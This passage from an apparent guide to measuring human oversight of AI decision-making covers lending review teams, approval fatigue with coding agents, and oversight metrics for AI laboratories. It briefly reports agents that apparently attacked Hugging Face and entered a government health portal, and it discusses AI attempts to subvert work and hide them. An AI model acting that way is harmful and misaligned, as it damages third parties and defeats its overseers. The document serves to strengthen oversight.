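The lender can often measure the effect of human review without withholding review from anyone. Every file contains the AI's recommendation, which is what the lender would have decided without a reviewer. In the random sample of 400 cases described earlier, blind re-review would find about 20 wrong recommendations by the AI and about eight wrong decisions by Team A.

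This method can't measure how decisions turn out. If a reviewer refuses an applicant whom the AI would have approved, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. It also misses side effects, such as applicants who give up because review takes too long. To measure outcomes and side effects, the lender has to compare groups of cases or time periods.

| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
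|---|---|---|
| Two review designs, with cases assigned at random | Which design leads to better decisions | Doesn't compare either design with no review |
| Random low-risk cases without review | What review adds in those cases, including delay | Says little about riskier cases |
| Staggered introduction, branch by branch in random order | What changes when review begins | Few branches, so chance matters a great deal |
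| Before-and-after data | Whether results changed when review began | Other things may have changed at the same time |
| Appeals | Confirmed errors and their causes | Most people don't appeal |

Comparing two review designs raises the fewest ethical problems because every applicant still gets a reviewer. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically than when they were encouraged to accept them automatically. An organisation can also randomise how much power people have to depart from the AI. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a randomly chosen half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score.

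*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender hides the AI's recommendation from reviewers in a random half of its 10,000 cases, and the reviewers approve 3,500 loans in each half. A decision counts as wrong if the lender approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid.

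| Invented figures for the example lender | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 3,380 | 3,300 |
| Approved and defaulted | 120 | 200 |
| Good payers refused | G − 3,380 | G − 3,300 |
| Wrong decisions | G − 3,260 | G − 3,100 |

G is the number of good payers among all applicants in each half. The lender doesn't know G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when the lender subtracts one total from the other. Reviewers made about 160 fewer wrong decisions with the recommendation than without it. The method requires that the recommendation affect repayment only through the reviewer's decision, so reviewers shouldn't discuss the recommendation with applicants.

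This comparison shows whether the AI helps reviewers, but the people running an oversight programme mainly need to know whether reviewers get better results than the AI would alone. The AI produces a recommendation even when reviewers can't see it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can also calculate the best and worst results it could have achieved alone. An organisation can therefore compare its reviewers with the AI even where the law requires a person to decide.

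One study applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in a random subset of cases. The assessment did not improve the judge's decisions. But the tool alone would have been significantly worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, and it would have demanded cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The judge disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 25% after seeing it. These interim results come from one county, but they show that people can sometimes improve on an algorithm by overriding it often.

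### When to withhold review

The most direct way to measure the effect of human review is to compare reviewed decisions with a group of decisions that were not reviewed. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The people in this experiment did the underwriting themselves instead of reviewing an AI's work, so the results don't show that reviewers would have made the algorithm's decisions worse.

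Testing only easy cases can hide differences between human and algorithmic decisions. In *Rise of the Machines*, people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. A lender that had tested only low-risk loans would have missed most of the difference. In another business, people might do better than the algorithm on the riskier cases.

Detecting small effects also takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting Team A's overall effect, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2%, the lender would need to re-read about 600 cases with review and 600 without. Among recommendations made with 99% confidence, the error rate falls only from 1% to about 0.8%, so the lender would need about 44,000 cases with review and 44,000 without. At 6,000 such cases a quarter, collecting them would take nearly four years. The lender could learn how review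 affects decision errors far sooner by re-reading the overrides of these recommendations.

Withholding review is unacceptable if an AI error could cause serious harm before anyone corrects it, or if the law requires a person to take part in the decision. A hospital should not leave suspected brain haemorrhages to an AI to get a cleaner comparison. A lender might reasonably withhold review from small credit-limit increases, if its lawyers agree and its quality team re-reads every case within days. In the UK, withholding review from a significant decision also triggers the legal duties to customers described earlier. The lender should decide in advance how many errors will end the trial.

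If the lender is introducing review for the first time, it can start in a few branches and add the others in random order. Every branch eventually gets review, and until then the lender can compare branches that have it with those still waiting. This comparison may understate the effect of review if reviewers in the first branches report faults that developers then fix for every branch.

Before-and-after data are easier to get but harder to interpret. A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, used only human decisions from 2016 to 2020, only AI decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers advised by an AI after that, according to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Comparing loan losses across these periods would mix the effect of each method with the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and other changes in the Chinese economy. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The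 Value of Man in AI + Man*, instead studied when the officers added most to profits beyond the AI's recommendations. The officers added more when decisions involved more "soft" information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

Early results may also look better than later ones. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A lender that measures the effect of review only in the first quarter might miss such a decline.

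Organisations could use appeals to help compare reviewed and unreviewed cases, but only if people in both groups are equally likely to appeal. They may not be, since some applicants will appeal more readily if they learn that a machine refused them.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On average, the combinations did not achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

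Combining people with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

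These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published results from 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse the papers, and humans checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

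These results don't show that an organisation's own review does harm. The experiments varied greatly, and many tested people using AI as an aid, rather than trained reviewers with independent evidence and the time to read it. The researchers also pooled measures such as speed, accuracy and quality, without weighting errors by the harm they would cause. The results do mean that an organisation needs evidence if it assumes a person must improve on a capable AI. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call this finding exploratory. The lender could try this by having the AI check the arithmetic while reviewers judge whether an applicant's income is likely to last.

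### Fairness between groups

Review can reduce the total number of errors and still treat some people worse than others. Suppose 7,000 of the lender's applicants are men and 3,000 are women, and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases in each group.

| Invented figures for Team A | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 350 | 150 |
| Errors caught | 280 | 70 |
| False overrides | 20 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 90 (1.3%) | 110 (3.7%) |

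The totals are the same as before, and both groups gain from review, but the reviewers have created a gap between the groups that was not in the AI's decisions. The lender should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, since two groups could have the same error rate while one receives most of the wrongful refusals. A random sample of 400 cases would include only about six AI errors affecting women, so the quality team needs a larger sample before it compares groups.

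In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Their experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking in Germany and Italy. Another 528 people played the applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" AI, which did not.

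Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

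Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so frequent overrides were not evidence of good oversight.

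Participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and had no documents to check, so they had less chance to correct the AI than a credit officer would. The main comparison is with professionals who had no AI, so it shows that discrimination persisted under human oversight, but not how much worse the generic AI would have been alone. In interviews, participants said that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and that they lacked feedback on whether their decisions were right.

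By contrast, NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters in its study produced lists of candidates that were fairer in terms of gender than the AI's own, and that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest lists. The recruiters could search for further candidates themselves, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Neither a fair model nor a human reviewer guarantees a fair result, so an organisation needs to measure the final decisions for each group.

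### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Some loan files support more than one reasonable decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable in such ambiguous cases. But if two senior credit officers disagree about a seasonal worker's application, the lender can't fairly count either decision as an error.

The lender should report contested cases separately and test whether they could change its conclusion. Suppose that, in the sample of 400, the AI made 20 clear errors, Team A made eight, and the second and third readers can't settle another 30 cases. If Team A's reviewers changed the AI's answer in six of those 30, the worst case is that all six changes were wrong. Team A would then have 14 errors, still fewer than the AI's 20. If the reviewers had changed 15, Team A could have as many as 23 errors, and the lender couldn't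 claim that review had reduced the total.

For contested cases, the lender can check whether reviewers considered the relevant facts, gave a reason that the file supports, and treated similar applicants alike. If reviewers often disagree about the same kind of applicant, the credit policy probably needs a clearer rule.

### Purposes that error counts miss

People may want a human to take part in a decision even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. The legal article *Better together* treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness with human intervention in automated decisions. An applicant may want someone to listen to her, explain the refusal and take responsibility for it. Treating her as a person with something to say also respects her dignity.

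These purposes need their own measures. The lender can record how long refused applicants wait to speak to someone who can change the decision. It can ask them whether they understood the reason for the refusal and had a chance to correct the facts, and check whether the explanation they received matches the file. A satisfaction score alone would be misleading, because applicants might give a high score to a polite conversation with someone who can't change anything.

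An organisation can also use accountability as an excuse for review that does no good. The EDPS warns against using a human to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions. If Team B adds 300 errors a quarter, the lender can't justify the team's work by saying that applicants deserve a human decision. Most applicants never meet the reviewer, who spends only a few minutes on their file. They might be better served if the reviewers spent their time hearing objections instead, and the lender should consider this before it decides to withdraw or replace review.

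## Indicators for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Until now the example lender's AI has made one recommendation per applicant, and a reviewer could compare it with the file before anything happened. An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and many of them take effect at once. Most research on human oversight concerns conventional AI, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so the evidence on agents is recent and comes mainly from programmers. (The lender's figures below are again invented.)

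### Harmless steps and 27-second reviews

The lender has an agent complete unfinished loan applications. One form lacks an income figure. The agent finds a figure in the applicant's file from three years ago, copies it into the form, marks the form complete and sends a loan offer. The lender permits every one of these actions, and copying a number looks like clerical work, but together they produce an offer based on an income that the applicant may no longer have. A reviewer who sees the actions one at a time, mixed with actions from other applications, is unlikely to notice the problem. To judge the agent's work, the reviewer needs to see the instruction, all the actions in order and the result.

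Reviewers don't have time to check every action anyway. The agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and the lender assigns two extra reviewers to it full time, with 900 minutes a day between them. That leaves 27 seconds per action, compared with 12 minutes for each loan recommendation. Spending even two minutes on each action would take nine reviewers.

### What happens when people approve every action

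Many agents ask the user's permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long did this by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate is weak evidence about the quality of oversight, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

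Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check. But the human catch rate is so low that, even with these limitations, having people approve every action is unlikely to be an effective safeguard.

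Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents for such failures. An agent generates plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them, while the user is also trying to get work done. After enough approval requests, users stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Users who leave work to an agent also lose track of what is happening and get less practice at doing the work themselves, so they are less prepared to step in when the agent fails. Developers may also treat approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the next version will learn to produce more of them, and users will scrutinise them even less.

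This position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner, and some of it comes from people writing essays with AI. The training loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

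### Reviewing fewer actions and choosing them better

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce. They recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone, using software for checks that need no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. The agent should stop for explicit approval before it does anything consequential.

The lender could call an action consequential if staff can't fully undo it, or if it could hurt someone before they do. Sending an offer, releasing money and changing a customer's bank details would all qualify. If 60 of the day's 2,000 actions are consequential, two reviewers can spend ten minutes on each and still have 300 minutes left. In that time they can read 20 complete tasks, picked at random, to look for harm that built up through minor actions.

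Agents elsewhere may take even fewer actions that need a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the lender would have 16 such actions a day and 56 minutes for each. But it shouldn't borrow the figure, because almost half of the actions came from software engineering, Anthropic's own model classified them, and a reversible action can still do damage. For example, an agent that shows one customer's file to another can withdraw it, but the other customer has already seen it.

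Choosing actions this way may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because a queue of risky actions should contain a larger share of errors than a queue of all actions.

The coverage figure depends on an accurate list of consequential actions. If reviewers check 58 of the 60 listed actions in time, coverage is 97%. But if the lender has wrongly classed 1% of the other 1,940 actions as minor, there are about 79 consequential actions and coverage is 73%. The quality team can estimate this error rate by reclassifying 300 randomly chosen minor actions, of which about three would turn out to be consequential in this example. The count must also include actions taken while approval is switched off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

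Reviewing the agent's plan is another way to save time, and people seem to engage more with plans than with requests to approve single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single-action requests. Some users presumably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a catch rate. An agent may also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. The lender should therefore compare approved plans with the action log and report the share of tasks in which the agent took a consequential action outside the plan.

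These are the main indicators for the lender's agent:

| Indicator | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of consequential actions | Consequential actions reviewed before taking effect ÷ all consequential actions | Consequential actions wrongly classed as minor |
| Approval rate | Requests approved ÷ requests shown to a person | Whether the approvals were right |
| Interruption rate | Tasks that a person interrupted ÷ tasks run | Why the person stepped in |
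| Alerts examined | Automated alerts that a person examined ÷ alerts raised | Harm that raised no alert |
| Time to detect | Time when a person recognised the problem − time when it began | Problems that nobody has found |
| Time to stop | Time when the agent could no longer act − time when a person recognised the problem | Damage done before then |
| Time to notify | Time when the lender told those affected − time when a person recognised the problem | How long the problem went unnoticed |

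### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

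That would be the kind of adaptation Mitchell and colleagues doubt. But the figures don't show that the interruptions prevented errors. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had got enough help. People who found the agent hard to supervise may also have given up long before their 750th session.

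A fall in interruptions is as ambiguous as a fall in the override rate. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate suggests this fall was a good sign, so the lender should report interruptions next to the results of the complete tasks its reviewers read.

An organisation should also break down its figures on human involvement by task difficulty. Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 87% of its customers' agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. An average over all tasks would hide this difference. Both figures may understate human involvement, because some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

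Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that a reviewer's attention is fading: review time stays the same as the agent's work gets more complex, the reviewer disagrees with the agent less over time, or the reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The lender could track the last sign by measuring the share of consequential approvals in which the reviewer opened the underlying documents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may start trying to satisfy the measure, which here would mean opening documents without reading them. They also recommend planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session, the lender should plant errors both early and late in the day and compare the results.

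### What stable merge and revert rates can show

Programmers usually propose a software change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. If the change causes trouble, somebody can revert it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

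They roughly managed it. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total volume had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |
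| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because volume grew so much. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, but their number grew roughly ninefold. Reviews with a written comment increased only in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

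He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell by six percentage points. Whether flat or falling, the rate is almost useless for judging the quality of review, because reviewers help to determine it and can raise it by approving everything.

The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, when they should have jumped if weaker review had let through many changes that obviously broke the software. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

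A stable revert rate isn't evidence that human review still works. Developers revert only the faults that somebody notices, and a security hole or badly organised code may go unnoticed for months. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so when volume is growing fast, reverts of last month's faults make up a small share of this month's pull requests. And the rate would stay flat if human review had never caught much. To tell these explanations apart, a company could have experienced engineers re-review a random sample of merged changes, some with human comments and some without.

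The company had generous AI budgets and a public target, so other firms may see a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents can't explain all of the difference from other contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person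 with AI closed without explicit review.

### Alerts and delays

An organisation that can't review every action may rely on software to pick out the ones a person should see. Cognizant, an IT services company, requires people to approve transactions that its internal agents initiate. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the company is gradually letting agents act alone unless the system flags something, and that another agent often does the flagging.

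The share of alerts that a person examines shows whether the monitoring gets human review. If the lender's monitoring raises 120 alerts a day and reviewers open 90, the figure is 75%, and the head of the team should ask which 30 they skipped. Even a figure of 100% would not cover harm that raised no alert. The automated check in Anthropic's test let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and reviewing every alert would not have found them. The lender can estimate how much its own monitor misses by running known bad actions in a test copy of its systems.

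A set number of alerts can also trigger human review. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the automated check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

When prevention fails, the damage depends on how quickly people find the problem, stop the agent and warn those affected. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. In the other incident, an agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

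| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the event to OpenAI's discovery of its agents' role | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to notification | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 10 to 40 days |
| Start of the event to notification | – | 84 days |

The ranges cover every possible date in August. The attack at Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI traced it, so even an instant stop button would have come too late. The critical delay was the time to detect the attack, and an organisation that tests only its stop button would have missed that delay.

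The Medicare case shows why the starting point matters. If OpenAI learned of the event on 31 August, it told the government within ten days, which might look respectable in a report that measured from discovery. For the people whose records such a portal holds, the wait was 84 days. The lender should report both intervals and list its few serious incidents individually instead of averaging them. An average can also get worse for a good reason, such as when the lender properly searches its old logs for the first time and finds a fault from last year.

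The lender can judge delays more easily by counting the actions its agent takes during them. The agent takes about 2,000 actions in a 450-minute working day, so taking ten minutes to stop it allows about 44 more, and failing to notice a fault for nine working days allows about 18,000. Since real emergencies are rare, most of the evidence about stopping the agent will have to come from drills.

### Metrics proposed for AI laboratories

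AI companies increasingly use agents to develop the next generation of AI, so they have a particular interest in whether people can still oversee the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work or making more serious mistakes, even if reviewers do what they did before. They can also narrow it, for instance by freeing researchers from routine work or helping them check results.

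Six of the 14 metrics in the paper bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility, as the paper rates it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |
| Researchers' time | Share of working time spent reviewing AI output | Moderate | Time isn't quality, and tracking it invades privacy |
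| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff survey on AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts detected in a controlled experiment | Low to moderate | Test conditions differ from real work |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine the work | Low to moderate | AI may hide its attempts |
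| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI outputs with defects, by type of human review | Low to moderate | Some defects stay hidden |

These are proposals, and the paper reports no results from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with permission lists, researchers' time and the survey on high-stakes decisions. These are sensible first steps, but they mostly show what people are supposed to do and how long they spend on it, so a company could publish all three without revealing whether its reviewers catch any problems.

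Better monitoring will raise the count of subversion incidents, so the company should report how much activity it monitored and by what method. Readers can then tell whether a higher count reflects a more dangerous AI or closer monitoring.

The retrospectives come closest to measuring whether oversight works, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. For each sampled output, the company would record what review it received, what defects came to light and when. If a laboratory eventually finds 40 defects in a sample of AI-written code, and reviewers had caught 28 of them before release, the catch rate is at most 70%, since more defects may still turn up. (These figures are invented too.)

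Comparing defects across types of review is harder because companies tend to review their riskiest code most carefully, and that code may contain more defects however good the reviewers are. A laboratory could then find more defects in carefully reviewed code and wrongly conclude that careful review is useless. It can avoid this mistake by randomly assigning changes of similar risk to quick or thorough review, as long as the quick review is safe enough for that kind of change.

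## Setting targets and thresholds

Once an organisation has chosen its indicators, it has to decide which values are acceptable and what will happen when a value is not. This works best in a fixed order:

1. Measure a baseline over at least one quarter.
2. State how much harm the organisation will tolerate.
3. Work out the catch rate that this requires.
4. Set an amber threshold, which calls for an investigation, and a red one, which calls for protective action.
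5. Write down who must do what, and by when, if a figure crosses either threshold.

(The lender's figures are again invented.)

### From tolerated harm to a catch rate

In its baseline quarter, the lender learned that its AI makes about 500 errors in 10,000 recommendations and that its reviewers caught 70 of 100 seeded errors. The lender still has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable. In *Building Effective Risk Monitoring in AI Governance Programs*, Kornutick distinguishes an organisation's risk appetite, its general willingness to take risks, from its risk tolerance, which translates that willingness into specific thresholds for each AI project. She wants risk, legal, compliance and security staff to help set the appetite.

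If the lender measures how well reviewers perform before setting a target, people may come to regard that current performance as good enough. The lender can avoid this by showing its board the AI's error rate and examples of the harm, but withholding the reviewers' catch rate until the board has set a target.

Suppose the board will tolerate 150 missed errors a quarter. For N recommendations, an AI error rate of e and a tolerance of T missed errors:

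Minimum catch rate = 1 − T ÷ (N × e)

For the lender, the minimum is 1 − 150 ÷ 500, or 70%. This assumes that people review every case. If they review only 99% of cases, they can't catch errors in the other 1%, and the minimum rises to about 70.7%.

The required catch rate is uncertain because the error rate is an estimate. If that estimate came from re-reading 400 cases and finding 20 errors, the AI could plausibly be making between about 330 and 760 errors a quarter, and reviewers would need to catch between 54% and 80% of them. The lender can start with 70% and revise it as it re-reads more cases. If reviewers catch real errors less often than seeded ones, the target for seeded errors has to be higher.

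A single total can also hide the harm that matters most. In the baseline test, reviewers caught 85% of the errors that would have led to unaffordable loans and 60% of those that would have led to wrongful refusals. If the AI's 500 real errors divide in the same way as the seeded ones, 200 would lead to unaffordable loans and 300 to wrongful refusals. Reviewers would then miss 30 of the first and 120 of the second, or 150 in total. A board that wanted no more than 90 wrongful refusals would need a separate limit for them, and the 120 missed would exceed it.

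The lender must redo the calculation whenever the AI changes. If errors rise to 800 a quarter, reviewers must catch at least 81% of them to stay within the lender's tolerance of 150. If errors fall to 100, the lender would meet that tolerance without any review, and reviewers would have a target only if the lender had set a separate limit on serious errors.

Sometimes a tolerance requires a higher catch rate than reviewers can achieve. To miss no more than 25 errors, reviewers who now catch 70% of errors would have to catch 95%. Telling them to be more suspicious would mostly produce false overrides. The lender would do better to improve the AI, add a second reviewer for the riskiest loans, or stop using the AI for those loans.

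The lender also needs a limit on false overrides. Suppose it allows 95 a quarter, or 1% of correct recommendations. A few dozen control cases can't measure a rate that low, but the quality team can check the limit by re-reading a sample of overrides. Reviewers who just meet both targets make 350 correct overrides and 95 false ones, so about 79% of their overrides are correct. The team can compare the percentage in its sample with that figure.

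### Four kinds of threshold

| Kind | Example | The lender's threshold | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Coverage | 99% for the quarter; red in any week below 98.5% | Every required review should happen, with a small allowance for breakdowns |
| Minimum | Seeded-error catch rate | Amber below 70%, red below 60% | Higher is better, as long as false overrides stay within their limit |
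| Range | Override rate | Investigate below 3.5% or above 6% | Too few and too many overrides can both be bad signs |
| Trend only | Escalations | Investigate a marked change | Nobody knows the right number |

The override range follows from the other targets. Catching 70% of 500 errors takes at least 350 overrides, or 3.5% of cases. Catching all 500 and making all 95 of the allowed false overrides gives 595, or about 6%. A rate below the range means that either reviewers are missing too many errors or the AI has improved, while a rate above it means that either they are overturning too many good recommendations or the AI has got worse. A rate inside the range does not prove that reviewers are doing well, since Team B had an override rate of 4% but caught only 10% of errors.

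For the same reason, no override rate can be right for every organisation. Take reviewers as good as Team A, who catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 0.5% of correct outputs. They will override about 1.2% of outputs if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, about 4% if it is wrong in 5%, and about 14% if it is wrong in 20%. They would break an industry rule that override rates should lie between 5% and 10% in all three cases, although they review equally well in each. The right rate also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital that would rather repeat ten harmless scans than miss one tumour should expect more overrides than a shop checking product descriptions. The EDPS likewise says that no single model of oversight fits every system.

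### False alarms and missed declines

Suppose the lender places 20 seeded errors a quarter and sets its red threshold at 60%. A team whose true catch rate is 70% will catch 14 on average, but by bad luck it will catch 11 or fewer, and so score below 60%, in about 11% of quarters. A team whose true rate has dropped to 50% will score below 60% in about 75% of quarters, so the lender will miss the problem in the other 25%.

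These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of catches if every seeded error is equally hard to catch and reviewers judge each one independently. In a spreadsheet, =BINOM.DIST(11, 20, 0.7, TRUE) gives the 11%. With 40 seeded errors, a score below 60% means 23 catches or fewer. The probability of such a score is 6.3% for the team at 70% and 86.6% for the team at 50%, so doubling the number of tests reduces both kinds of mistake.

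| Seeded errors | Red threshold | Flagged if true rate is 70% | Flagged if 60% | Flagged if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below 60% | 11% | 40% | 75% |
| 40 | Below 55% | 1% | 21% | 68% |
| 40 | Below 60% | 6% | 43% | 87% |
| 40 | Below 65% | 19% | 68% | 96% |
| 100 | Below 60% | 1% | 46% | 97% |

Moving the threshold, by contrast, reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each. A false alarm means some extra testing and re-reading for the lender. An unnoticed fall from 70% to 50% lets through another 100 errors a quarter, so it makes sense to accept an occasional false alarm.

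The lender used 100 seeded errors for its baseline, but preparing and replacing that many files takes a lot of senior officers' time, so it settles on 40 errors and 40 controls a quarter. It sets the red threshold at 60%, which means a team that catches 70% of errors will set off a false alarm about once in four years. Because there are only about 13 seeded errors a month, the lender looks at the monthly figure but applies the thresholds to the quarterly one.

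By contrast, a team whose true rate is exactly at the amber threshold of 70% will score below it in 42% of quarters. An amber result should therefore lead to something that takes little effort, such as reading the missed cases together. A team that wants to stay out of amber needs a true rate some way above 70%. At 80%, it would score below 70% in only about 4% of quarters.

### Control charts and pooling

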